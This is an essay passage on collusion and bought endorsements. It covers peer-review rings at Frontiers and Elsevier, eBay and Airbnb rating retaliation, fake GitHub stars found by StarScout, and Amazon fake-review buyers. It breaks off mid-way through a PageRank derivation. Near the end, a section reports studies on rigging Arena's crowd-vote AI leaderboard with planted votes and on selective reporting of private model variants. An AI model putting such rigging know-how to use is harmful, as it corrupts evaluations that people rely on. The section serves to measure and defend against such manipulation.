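The publisher Frontiers prints the reviewers' names on every article, and a reader spotted a conflict of interest that might have compromised the review of one of them. Frontiers' investigators then went through the authors' earlier submissions, publications and co-authors, and found a network of about 35 authors who were "potentially colluding". In *Frontiers' Research Integrity team uncovers peer review manipulation network* (2025), the publisher announced that it was retracting 122 articles in five journals, and accused the network's members of reviewing with undisclosed conflicts of interest and manipulating citations.

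According to Retraction Watch's *Frontiers to retract 122 articles* (2025), 53 of the articles appeared in *Frontiers in Psychology*, 33 in *Frontiers in Environmental Science* and 29 in *Frontiers in Energy Research*. Most dated from 2022, so removing them took about three years. A PubPeer commenter had pointed out that the reviewer of one energy paper had previously co-written a paper with one of its authors. The reviewer had also edited the collection that included the energy paper.

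Frontiers linked the network to more than 4,000 articles at seven other publishers, but said only that the articles would justify further scrutiny. It offered to share its method with those publishers but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell how many articles the method would flag in an honest group of frequent collaborators. According to the retraction notices, investigators could not determine whether all the authors, editors and reviewers knew of the misconduct. One reader of Retraction Watch objected that in some fields almost everyone has written a paper with everyone else, so banning past co-authors from reviewing would leave no competent reviewers.

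### Comparable cases in 2026

Elsevier's *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* has retracted 120 papers since June 2026 over what it called "systematic, coordinated, and widespread" manipulation of peer review. Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues* reports that the papers came from special issues, which are themed collections edited by outside researchers as guests. A guest editor has the same power over reviewers as an ordinary editor, but no long record at the journal to examine.

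The case also shows how little two lists of suspect papers can overlap. Fabian Wittmers, a researcher at Oregon State University, had reported 352 of the journal's papers since April 2025. Only one of them was among the 120, and the journal had retracted 11 others for different reasons. The journal published about 20,000 papers in 2024 and 2025, and random lists of 120 and 352 of those papers would share about two. Either the publisher has not acted on most of Wittmers's reports, or checking what papers contain identifies different papers than checking how they passed review.

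Undisclosed ties are far more common than known rings. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies on collaborations* (2026) describes a tool that searches publication records for past collaborations between authors and the editors who handled their papers. The tool found more than 10,000 papers at PLOS and MDPI that broke the publishers' own rules. ScienceWatchdog.id's *Ribuan Artikel Ilmiah Memiliki Potensi Konflik Kepentingan antara Editor dan Penulis* (2026), apparently describing the same study, gives the total as 10,695 out of more than 500,000, or about 2%. If PLOS ONE's retraction rate of one in 400 is typical, journals have retracted far fewer papers than that. A past collaboration is therefore a good reason to change the editor but poor evidence of a ring. Investigators in the PLOS ONE case also had other evidence, including the authors' requests for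 particular editors and the unusual number of submissions.

### Detection depends on published names

Few journals make this kind of detection possible. Some name the editor who handled each article, but only a small number, including PLOS ONE and Hindawi's journals, have let researchers download the names in bulk. Wiley has since stopped offering the Hindawi files, although copies survive in public archives. Authors are also hard to identify. Richardson and colleagues could match only 8.8% of PLOS ONE's authors to a unique identifier, so they could not test most authors for steering papers to flagged editors. Even at journals that name editors, the public record covers only accepted papers, so researchers cannot use it to find editors who reject rivals or to count how many submissions from friends an editor turned down.

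Publishing names also helps colluders. Random assignment at conferences makes it harder for partners to check on each other, but an author can see from the reviewer's name on a journal article who delivered the favour. Journals could offset this by choosing editors partly by lot and refusing authors' requests for particular ones. PLOS ONE is already supposed to assign editors at random, but Richardson and colleagues note that it struggles to find them and lets authors suggest them, so an author may well get the one they want.

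The publishers have mostly added checks for conflicts of interest. PLOS ONE increased its screening of ties between authors and editors after the 2022 case and kept some of the details secret so that nobody could work around them. Frontiers now uses software to verify reviewers' and editors' conflict-of-interest statements, which it did not do when it published most of the 122 articles. Elsevier tightened its vetting of guest editors. None of them has published figures on whether these checks reduced manipulation.

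A successful check may also just move the trade to other journals. Richardson and colleagues followed the Academic Research and Development Association, a business that advertises guaranteed publication in a list of journals, which grew from 14 in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When the citation database Scopus dropped a group of them in 2020 and 2021, the business removed those journals from its website in May 2021 and added new ones.

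## Buyers and sellers who rate each other: eBay and Airbnb

Ratings on the auction site eBay drifted upwards among strangers who had arranged nothing, whereas conference reviewers and journal editors who trade favours have to find partners. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, followed 1,000 sellers for five months of 1999 and found that 89% of buyer–seller pairs dealt with each other only once.

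After each eBay sale, the buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative and add a line of text. eBay posted each rating immediately and gave every user a score equal to the number of people who had rated them positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. The score combined ratings received as a buyer and as a seller, so a bad rating for a purchase would count against someone who later wanted to sell.

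On eBay, whoever rated second could see the first rating and respond to it, so a seller could wait for the buyer to rate first. Strangers who trade conference reviews can't do this within a single round. A buyer who complained risked a negative rating in response, while a satisfied buyer could expect a positive one in return.

An unhappy buyer who leaves a positive rating to get one back is vouching collusively, even though the two never agreed on anything. An unhappy buyer who stays silent for fear of a bad rating in return also makes the seller's record look better than it should, though this isn't vouching.

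### Ninety-nine per cent positive

Resnick and Zeckhauser examined 36,233 sales from 1999. Buyers rated the seller in about 52% of them, and 99.1% of those ratings were positive.

| Buyer's rating of the seller | Seller rated buyer positively | Seller rated buyer neutral or negative | Seller left no rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 15,122 | 17 | 3,430 |
| Neutral or negative | 35 | 54 | 84 |
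| None | 6,403 | 342 | 10,746 |

When both sides left a rating, sellers gave a positive one to 99.8% of the buyers who had praised them but to only 39.3% of the buyers who had complained. Retaliation would produce this pattern, but as Resnick and Zeckhauser acknowledge, so would a parcel lost in the post, which annoys both sides.

The order of the ratings helps separate the two explanations. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels studied 700,000 eBay sales from 2006 and 2007 in seven countries in *Engineering Trust* (2012). The correlation between the two sides' ratings, measured by Kendall's tau on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. In more than 85% of the sales where both sides complained, the seller complained second. Sellers typically answered a bad rating with a bad one within a day, but took about three days to answer a good one.

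Part of this gap may have causes other than retaliation. A seller who rates first usually does so when the payment arrives, before anyone knows whether the buyer will like the goods, so the two ratings describe different things. Both sides might also complain on the same day because their attempt to settle a dispute has just failed. Neither explanation applies to the laboratory experiment by Bolton and colleagues, described below. Its buyers paid automatically, so sellers had nothing to complain about except a bad rating, and they still retaliated.

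Retaliation gains a seller nothing in the current sale, but Bolton and colleagues suggest several motives. Some sellers may be angry, and others may want future buyers to see that they retaliate against complaints. From 2004, eBay also removed ratings that both parties agreed to withdraw, so a seller could answer a negative rating with another and then offer to cancel both. This was the closest eBay's rules came to allowing an open trade of ratings.

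Both sides left a bad rating in only about 1% of the sales that both had rated, but the threat of retaliation affected many more. Two-thirds of the eBay users in one dataset had a perfect record, so ratings gave buyers little help in choosing between them. Reciprocity also had a benefit, because sellers who promised a rating in return prompted satisfied buyers to rate sales that would otherwise have gone unrated.

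### Estimating dissatisfaction from silence

Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, tried to estimate how many buyers were unhappy but said nothing. They used 51,062 sales of rare coins from 2002. About 99% of the buyers' ratings were positive, but nearly a third of buyers left none.

Their method assumes that people either rate truthfully or stay silent. A simplified version with two outcomes shows how it works. Its figures are invented, but the shares of silent buyers are close to those in the coin sales.

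| Seller's rating of the buyer | Buyer rates positive | Buyer rates negative | Buyer silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 72% | 1% | 27% |
| Negative | 24% | 7% | 69% |

Let g be the chance that a satisfied buyer leaves a rating and b the chance that a dissatisfied one does. The share of positive ratings in each row is the share of satisfied buyers multiplied by g, so dividing by g recovers the share of satisfied buyers. Dividing the share of negative ratings by b recovers the dissatisfied share, and the two must add up to the whole row:

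0.72/g + 0.01/b = 1

0.24/g + 0.07/b = 1

The only solution is g = 0.8 and b = 0.1. In the top row, 90% of buyers were therefore satisfied, although 99% of the ratings buyers posted there were positive. The method needs two groups of sales that differ in how well they went, and the seller's ratings are used to form them.

The simple version assumes that one side's rating doesn't influence the other's, which is false on eBay. Dellarocas and Wood's full model therefore uses the order and date of each rating, and allows for mild and severe dissatisfaction. They estimate that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied. Mildly dissatisfied buyers almost never said so, and only 2.6% left a rating if the seller hadn't yet rated them.

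The model also estimates that, after a seller left a positive rating, satisfied buyers became 3.3 times as likely to rate at any given moment, mildly dissatisfied buyers about a third as likely, and very dissatisfied buyers 2.5 times as likely. Goodwill would not explain the increase among very dissatisfied buyers, but fear of retaliation would, because a seller could rate each sale only once and a buyer who already had a positive rating could complain safely.

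The 20% estimate is less certain than the finding that some disappointed buyers stay silent. The model's estimate of mild dissatisfaction relies on neutral ratings, and buyers left only 163 of those. Most of the sellers' negative ratings concerned buyers who never paid, and people who have backed out of a sale may stay silent for reasons other than disappointment. A dissatisfied buyer also does not always indicate a bad seller, because some buyers had misunderstood how eBay worked.

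### Two repairs, tested in a laboratory

Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on how to stop retaliation and compared two designs. One revealed both sides' ratings at the same time. The other kept the open ratings but also let buyers rate the seller privately, with no way for the seller to answer.

In an April 2007 experiment, 192 students in Cologne traded for money over 60 rounds. In each round, one seller auctioned a good to three bidders, took the winner's payment and then chose the quality, from 0 to 100%. Each point of quality cost the seller one unit of currency and was worth one to three units to the buyer, so honest trade benefited both, but a seller who would never trade again did best by delivering nothing. Leaving a rating cost one unit. Each student used only one of the three rating systems.

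| | Open ratings | Simultaneous reveal | Open ratings plus private rating by buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers who left an open rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left one | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two sides' open ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Gain in market efficiency over open ratings | none | 16% | 27% |

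Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved. It was 47% with open ratings. Only the 27% gain was statistically significant. Each system had just eight independent groups of traders, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from simultaneous reveal. The private rating also used a five-point scale instead of a three-point one. When Bolton and colleagues separated the effects of secrecy and the finer scale, they found that both made ratings more informative.

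The gain came from a change in how buyers scored sellers. With open ratings, buyers who received goods of middling quality tended to rate the seller leniently, so mediocre sellers looked like good ones. Under both alternatives, buyers rated goods of 40–99% quality more strictly, and sellers who delivered better quality earned more later.

### How eBay's changes worked in practice

eBay chose the private ratings and introduced them in the spring of 2007. Buyers could now give one to five stars for the item's description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay showed only averages, and only after ten ratings, so that a seller could not tell who had given which stars.

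Some buyers immediately used the two systems to give opposite verdicts on the same sale. Among buyers whose stars averaged 1, the lowest possible, about 15% left the seller a positive open rating, as did 30% of those whose stars averaged 2. This is the clearest evidence of insincere praise in the eBay data. It contradicts Dellarocas and Wood's assumption that nobody lies, and suggests that some dissatisfied buyers leave positive ratings while others stay silent. The positive ratings protected buyers from retaliation, since sellers retaliated 0.4% of the time when buyers gave the lowest stars but a positive open rating, compared with 47% when the open rating was negative.

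In May 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from leaving buyers anything but a positive rating. It said buyers had become afraid to give honest feedback, and that sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers did. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, tracked about 15,000 users from 2006 to 2009 to study the effect. The private star system had not changed, so it could serve as a separate measure of sellers' behavior.

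The open ratings of users who mostly sold fell at once, by about 0.7 percentage points, as buyers who no longer feared retaliation reported bad sales. Those of users who mostly bought did not change. Over the following year, the average number of stars rose from 4.71 to 4.76. That rise is small on the scale, but it is roughly the distance between the 40th and 60th percentiles of sellers' earlier scores. Sellers who had been below the median gained nearly three times as much as those above it. Sellers did not leave eBay at a higher rate, so Klein and colleagues conclude that poor sellers had mostly improved rather than left.

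Higher star ratings could also mean that unhappy buyers had stopped giving stars and were complaining in the open ratings instead. This is unlikely, because buyers gave slightly more sets of stars per open rating after the change. Klein and colleagues also considered discounts for large sellers, a new way of displaying listings and the state of the economy, and found none of them a likely cause. There was no comparable market without the change, so the evidence is good but weaker than a randomised experiment would provide.

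### Simultaneous reveal at Airbnb

Airbnb, the home-rental site, ran an experiment that Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018) describe in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*. In the control group, a review appeared as soon as a guest or host submitted it. In the treatment group, Airbnb hid each review until both the guest and the host had written one.

Hiding the reviews reduced both retaliation and returned favours, which lowered ratings. It also led people to write more reviews, which Fradkin and colleagues attribute to curiosity about what the other person had written and the wish to make one's own review visible. In the Cologne experiment, however, simultaneous reveal reduced the number of ratings. A rating there cost money and contained no text, so there was less reason for curiosity.

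The data Bolton and colleagues collected from other marketplaces are also mixed. After RentACoder, a site where clients hired programmers, switched to simultaneous reveal in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings dropped from 0.62 to 0.21. Programmers received fewer ratings and clients slightly more, but neither side's average rating changed significantly. On MercadoLivre, a Brazilian site that hid ratings for 21 days, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or withdrawn, compared with 1.4% on eBay in the United States. Brazilian buyers may also have had worse deliveries or different habits, so little of that gap can safely be attributed to the design.

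Simultaneous reveal therefore reliably makes two people's ratings less dependent on each other, but its effect on the average rating is uncertain. If most users were already honest and satisfied, it changes few ratings.

Under simultaneous reveal, a seller who expects a bad rating can decline to rate the buyer, which hides the complaint until the deadline and lets the seller cheat others in the meantime. Sellers in the Cologne experiment couldn't do this, so its results may overstate the benefits of the design.

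### What a one-sided system loses

Letting only buyers complain removes the seller's threat completely, but it also removes sellers' warnings about buyers. In the coin sales, 81% of the sellers' negative ratings were about buyers who never paid. eBay could do without this information because a seller keeps the goods until the money arrives, and because there was no way to bar people with bad records from bidding in advance.

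Airbnb hosts run a larger risk because they let strangers into their homes. Holtz and Fradkin point out in *Tit for Tat?* that Airbnb, the taxi service Uber and the freelance marketplace Upwork all use two-sided ratings, and that platforms use the records to help struggling users or remove those who behave badly.

Rating buyers may also improve their behavior. *You get what you give* presents a model in which each side makes more effort because the other does, and two-sided ratings reward that effort. In data from Airbnb, hosts who reciprocated more received higher ratings. On this view, some of the rise in ratings that looks like flattery comes from better stays. But the comparison is between different hosts, and more reciprocal hosts may also be better at getting guests to praise them.

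When only buyers can leave negative ratings, they can still threaten sellers with them. eBay sellers complained before 2008 that buyers used the threat of a bad rating to extract concessions, and that year's change left sellers unable to give a negative rating in return. eBay later stopped letting buyers and sellers withdraw ratings by mutual agreement, to prevent bargaining over them.

A platform may also receive fewer ratings if nobody can expect one in return. Bolton and colleagues estimated from a survey of 91 sellers that buyers rated about 41% of purchases on Amazon's German site, where sellers couldn't see other sellers' ratings of buyers. On eBay the figure was about 70%. The survey is small and the sites differ in other ways. But eBay sellers kept receiving stars at about the same rate in 2008, perhaps because they could still thank buyers with a positive rating.

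### Inflation without retaliation

Ratings stayed high after sellers lost the power to retaliate. In Klein and colleagues' sample, users' average share of positive ratings was 99.5% in the year to June 2009, up from 98.0% the year before. Better service probably explains some of that, but not all of it. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) describes a study of 44 million American sales in October 2011, more than three years after the change. Buyers left negative ratings on 0.39% of them and opened formal disputes on 1%. Even if every negative rating came from a disputed sale, about six in ten disputed sales received no negative rating.

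The study's explanation is that complaining is still more trouble than praising, because a seller may harass the buyer or threaten to sue. Other unhappy buyers don't bother to complain. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) reports an experiment in which Airbnb offered some guests a coupon for reviewing a listing that had no reviews. The extra reviews were more negative on average, so the guests who reviewed because of the coupon had been less happy than those who reviewed without one. Airbnb gave the coupon for any review, good or bad, whereas some sellers pay for praise. But the extra reviews did not change the number of nights the listings sold or improve the quality of later stays, so more complete information did not help much by itself.

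Inflated ratings can still be useful to a reader who knows how to discount them. Resnick and Zeckhauser calculated from the 1999 data that a seller with no record had a 1.91% chance of receiving a neutral or negative rating on the next sale. The chance was 0.18% for a seller with 100 positive ratings and 0.53% for one with 100 positive and three negative ratings. eBay's score would have been 100 for the first experienced seller and about 97 for the second, hiding a threefold difference in risk. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) fits a model of biased ratings to eBay's records and a survey. It finds that after 25 sales a buyer could identify the seller's type more than 95% of the time.

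The damage from rating inflation depends on whether it affects all sellers equally. Suppose that 1% of a good seller's sales and 5% of a poor seller's would draw a complaint if buyers spoke freely. If fear of retaliation prevents four in five complaints about both sellers, the rates fall to 0.2% and 1%. A sale by the poor seller is still five times as likely to draw a complaint, but readers have to wait five times as long to see one. If only the poor seller retaliates, both sellers receive complaints on 1% of sales, and readers can't tell them apart however many ratings they see.

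## Bought endorsements: GitHub stars, product reviews and AI leaderboards

Some sellers pay for praise instead of trading ratings. A search for reciprocity misses these vouches, but bulk orders leave another trace called synchrony, in which many accounts act on the same targets at nearly the same time. This happens because an account can usually vouch for a target only once, so a supplier needs many accounts to fill an order. Customers also want quick delivery, and the supplier reuses the same accounts for one customer after another.

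### How StarScout searches GitHub

GitHub is the main site where programmers share open-source software. Any user can give a star to a repository, the page that holds a project's files. A star is a weak vouch because many people use stars as bookmarks, but developers consult star counts when choosing software, and some investors do so when judging start-ups.

Merchants sell GitHub stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. Some users join exchanges where they star each other's projects. Other projects reward people for starring them. The database project OceanBase did this with gifts in 2021, and its chief technology officer later apologised. GitHub forbids all three practices.

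He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, describe StarScout, a program that searches the public archive of GitHub activity. The latest version of their study covers July 2019 to December 2024, a period with 326 million stars. StarScout works in three steps:

1. It finds accounts that starred one repository and did almost nothing else. They may have taken at most one other action, in the same repository on the same day. A real person might sign up, star a friend's project and never return, so StarScout counts such stars only where a repository has at least 50 of them.
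2. It finds groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository received stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days. The researchers call this pattern the lockstep signature.
3. It drops repositories that probably didn't order their suspect stars. A repository stays on the list only if it had a month with more than 50 suspect stars that made up over half of that month's total. Suspect stars must also exceed 10% of all its stars.

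The third step matters because fake accounts also star famous projects, apparently to look like ordinary users. Those projects receive fake stars that their maintainers never requested.

For the second step, StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook deployed against fake "Likes". CopyCatch starts from one repository, shifts the time window and looks for the largest group of accounts and repositories that fits the pattern. It repeats this until it can't improve the group. It doesn't check every combination, so it can miss groups.

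A rough calculation shows why lockstep is suspicious. About 1.8 million accounts were active on GitHub in March 2024. If 1,000 of them starred a repository, 50 accounts picked beforehand would supply 0.03 of those stars on average. Lockstep requires 25 in each of ten repositories. The true odds are less extreme, because StarScout looks for the most coordinated accounts instead of picking them beforehand, and because people who read the same newsletter tend to star the same projects.

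StarScout initially found about six million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories. It flagged 4.93 million of them for lockstep behavior and 1.06 million because they came from barely active accounts. The third step then narrowed the results to 3.81 million stars, 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts. The remaining stars are roughly 1.2% of all stars users gave in the period.

Campaigns became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. StarScout linked 3,499 repositories to campaigns that were active in July 2024, about a sixth of the repositories that received at least 50 stars that month. The archive keeps star records after a repository disappears, so GitHub's removal of older campaigns can't explain the rise. Most of the 18,617 repositories linked to campaigns reached few developers. Only 78 appeared on GitHub's Trending page, according to an archive of that page that covers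 five programming languages.

### What GitHub's deletions confirm

He, Kapravelos and colleagues could not check whether a given star was fake, and they didn't want to fund merchants by buying stars as bait. Instead, they looked at how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025.

| | Repositories gone | Accounts gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random comparison group | 5.0% | 3.5% |
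| Flagged before the third step | 70.1% | 18.8% |
| Flagged after the third step | 90.4% | 57.1% |

The filter helped most with the signal for barely active accounts. Only 14% of the repositories that signal flagged had disappeared, compared with 79% of those that also passed the filter.

A deletion suggests that something was wrong with a repository, but not that its owner bought stars, because GitHub also removes malware and pirated software, and owners can delete their own projects. Many of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that most were malware in disguise. The 43% of flagged accounts that were not deleted could be convincing fakes or innocent users.

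The researchers also tested StarScout on a known malware network, where it found 688 of 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of the accounts. This is good evidence that it can detect malware campaigns, but weaker evidence that it can detect a start-up buying a few hundred stars from realistic accounts.

Nobody knows how many of the flagged repositories are innocent. Even if 99% of StarScout's flags were correct, about 180 would be false positives. The researchers therefore avoid naming repositories unless they are obviously malicious, and they say their evidence alone cannot justify taking anything down. GitHub could investigate further because it can see users' IP addresses.

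The security company Socket uses the list to warn customers whose software depends on a flagged project. It raised this alert for 283 of about two million customer inventories. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) extends StarScout into a broader detector of abuse on GitHub.

### AI projects among the buyers

He, Kapravelos and colleagues read the descriptions of 580 of the surviving repositories to find out what they were for. The largest category was spam and phishing, with 131 repositories, followed by AI projects, with 96. Many of the AI projects were code for academic papers or start-ups' products. AI was the largest category among the 78 flagged repositories that had reached the Trending page, with 25.

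These figures overstate the share of AI projects among the flagged repositories. The researchers read every flagged repository that had trended or was linked to a published software package, but only a sample of the rest. In that sample, tutorials and demonstrations outnumbered AI projects by 61 to 45. Scaling up the sample gives fewer than 300 surviving AI repositories, under 2% of the 18,617.

*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) looks for suspicious stars on open-source frameworks for building teams of AI agents. It flags a star if at least two of three signs are present: the account is new, its profile is empty, and the repository received 50 or more stars in the same hour. A viral post can produce all three, because some readers create accounts to star the project. The study acknowledges that genuine enthusiasm also comes in bursts, and it treats suspicious-star rates below 5% as background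 noise.

### How long bought stars help

He, Kapravelos and colleagues used monthly records to test whether fake stars attract real ones. Their model compares each repository with itself over time, so lasting differences between projects, such as quality, do not explain the result. A 1% increase in fake stars went with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. In later months the association turned negative, at about −0.04%. A 1% increase in real stars went with 0.36% more real stars the next month and 0.15% more the month after, and the association stayed positive.

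The researchers conclude that the benefit of buying stars lasts less than two months, but they don't claim to have proved the cause. A project might buy stars because interest in it is about to fade, in which case the later decline would have happened anyway.

*Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) gives some independent support. It describes an experiment in which researchers added stars to software packages' repositories and found no effect on downloads. The accounts that gave the stars had followers with unrelated interests, so the experiment did not capture any effect of recommendations to friends. Buyers who want to impress an investor may not need downloads, and neither study measured whether stars help with that.

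### Watching sellers buy reviews on Amazon

Unlike StarScout, researchers who study Amazon's product reviews have directly observed the buyers of fake reviews. For *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022), research assistants visited private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. The researchers counted about 23 such groups a day, averaging 16,000 members and 568 requests each. A recruit buys the product, posts a five-star review and receives a refund from the seller. Because the purchase is real, allowing only verified buyers to post reviews doesn't stop the practice.

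The assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews, and the researchers chose 2,714 competing products for comparison. They then linked any two products that shared a reviewer. An ordinary product's reviewers come from millions of shoppers, but a seller who buys reviews has to find reviewers among the much smaller set of people who sell them.

If two products each have 100 reviewers drawn at random from 6.1 million shoppers, they share 0.0016 reviewers on average. If the reviewers come from a pool of 16,000 recruits, the average is 0.6, nearly 400 times as many. The gap is smaller in practice because real shoppers don't choose products at random, and someone who buys a tent may well review a sleeping bag too.

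The researchers computed how strongly each product was connected to others through shared reviewers, and how often those connected products also shared reviewers with each other. They trained a program on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest.

| Information the program used | Correct overall | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared reviewers | 82% | 80% | 16% |
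| Ratings, timing and similar data | 81% | 75% | 14% |
| Words of the reviews | 77% | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 60% | 34% | 21% |
| All of these | 86% | 83% | 12% |

Data on shared reviewers identified more of the sellers who bought reviews than any other single kind of information, and two network measures alone did almost as well as all four. Shared reviewers are also harder to disguise than the wording of a review, since sellers would have to find a larger pool of recruits. But review text produced less than half as many false positives, which matters more if a flag leads to a penalty.

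Sellers had bought reviews for about a third of the products in the study. At that rate, about 79% of the products that the full program flagged would have bought reviews. If sellers bought reviews for only 5% of the products on a site, the share would fall to 27%. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because sellers of some comparison products could have bought reviews in places that the assistants didn't watch.

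He, Hollenbeck and colleagues also tried the method without labels on 65,000 home and kitchen products, which they sorted into 20 clusters. Two clusters with 3.4% of the products held about 70% of those suspected of buying reviews. However, they identified the suspected products with their own trained program, which uses the same network measures, so the agreement is partly circular.

The timing of reviews can also be evidence of collusion. *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* describes "co-bursting", in which several reviewers post about the same set of products within a short period. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) reports that a search for bursts in public data found 92.2% of the recruited reviewers whom researchers had observed independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts, 87% involved products that sellers had promoted in the Facebook groups.

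The same study estimates that nearly one in five five-star reviews on Amazon in 2023 belonged to a structure that looked like coordinated recruitment. This estimate is much less certain than the other two figures, because the accuracy found for the top 100 bursts, which are the clearest cases, doesn't carry over to millions of weaker ones.

### What happened to ratings afterwards

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked products whose sellers recruited fake reviews. When a seller began recruiting, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5 and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. The ratings gain began to fade after about two weeks. When recruiting stopped, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Two months later, more than a fifth of ratings were one star among products that had been on sale for under 60 days.

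The products' ratings fell once real customers arrived, so the researchers conclude that mostly low-quality products bought reviews. Good new products might also buy reviews to get noticed, but their ratings should have held up. Some customers may have left one star because the praise had raised their hopes too high, but they were misled too.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products, versus 23% for the comparison products. The median deletion came 53 days after the review appeared, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days, so sellers kept most of the benefit.

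He, Hollenbeck and colleagues suggest that Amazon should show products with suspected fake reviews lower in its search results instead of banning their sellers. A ban would harm honest sellers whenever the flag was wrong, and it would give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for their competitors. Bought vouches in general have this weakness as evidence against the party they endorse, because the record doesn't show who paid for them.

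### Crowd votes on AI models

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, runs the best-known public ranking of AI models. Like the French government's site, it uses blind votes and a Bradley–Terry ranking. According to its *FAQ*, Arena counts only votes cast before the models' names appear, which makes it harder to vote for a favourite. Arena also sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks.

A small number of votes can change the ranking because the leading models are close together. Suppose two models have been compared 10,000 times and one leads by 5,050 votes to 4,950. Another 101 votes for the second model would put it ahead. The first model's lead could also be due to chance, since two equally good models would end up at least 100 votes apart about a third of the time.

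Studies since 2025 have measured how far this goes:

- In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), hundreds of new votes were enough to raise a model's position in a record of about 1.7 million.
- Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, put the number at roughly a thousand in an offline simulation without defences.
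- Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found that each of three kinds of manipulation could lift a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and all three together by up to 45.

All three studies used stored or simulated votes, so they measure how easily the rankings can be rigged, not how often they have been. Fleisig and colleagues say the weakness affects any Bradley–Terry ranking that lets the public write the questions, vote or submit models. The French site lets the public write questions and vote.

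A ranking can be fragile without cheating. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, it took 92 of 3,355. The researchers credit the experts and the questions for the difference, but MT-bench also had only six models, which leaves room for wider gaps between them. In professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team.

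Arena already had bot protection, limits on voting speed and a system for detecting malicious users when Huang, Nasr and colleagues began working with its developers. It then started adding logins and a CAPTCHA. The researchers' analysis suggests that these measures make an attack substantially more expensive, but it doesn't show how many false votes still get through.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes other safeguards. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking, and Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data. According to the *FAQ*, the published data includes the questions, the results and the pairs of models, so tracing which voters act together is mainly a job for Arena. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) recommends that operators report fragile rankings more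 cautiously and delay updates when a few votes have too much influence.

Developers can also rise in the rankings without any false votes. Arena lets them test several unreleased versions of a model in private. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average, purely by chance. Singh and colleagues criticised this kind of selective reporting in 2025, and Arena disputed parts of their critique. Arena now marks a score selected this way as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after its release, which removes the advantage.

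### Why a ring of experts may show no synchrony

StarScout would miss rings of conference reviewers who trade reviews. Its lockstep search needs at least 50 accounts, and a reviewing ring may have three members. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because a shared deadline synchronises honest reviewers too. A search for barely active accounts would also miss ring members who are real experts, because they have long and varied records.

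The difference comes from how much each vouch counts. One star adds almost nothing to a total of several thousand, so a buyer needs many quickly. A ring needs only a few reviews because each can tip a decision, and it can spread them over several years.

The Amazon method may carry over better, because it looks for a small pool of endorsers who serve many clients. In the PLOS ONE case, authors kept asking for the same editors. A broker with a dozen willing experts would likewise supply the same names to many clients.

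As with two-cycles, such overlaps can occur without collusion in small fields. If two applicants each pick three endorsers at random from a specialty of 20 people, they will share at least one about 40% of the time. In a field of 2,000, the figure is under 0.5%. Shared endorsers are therefore a reason to look closer only when the field is large enough that honest applicants would rarely choose the same people.

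## Networks of vouches, from web ranking to AI agents

A star count gives a fake account's vouch the same weight as an expert's. Some systems instead weight each vouch by the reputation of whoever gave it, which depends in turn on who vouched for them. Buying a thousand vouches from accounts with no reputation should have little effect in such a system, but the earliest well-known one was easy to exploit.

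### PageRank and the exchange of links

PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, treats a link as a vouch. It models a reader who clicks at random. At each step the reader follows a random link on the current page with probability 0.85 (the damping factor), and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random from all N pages. A page's score is the share of time the reader spends there, so the scores add up to 1 and the average is 1/N:

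score = 0.15/N + 0.85 × (the sum, over all pages that link here, of each page's score ÷ its number of links)

Suppose links from outside pages add x to the score of page A. A links only to page B, which has no other incoming links and links only back to A. Their scores are:

A = 0.15/N + x + 0.85 × B

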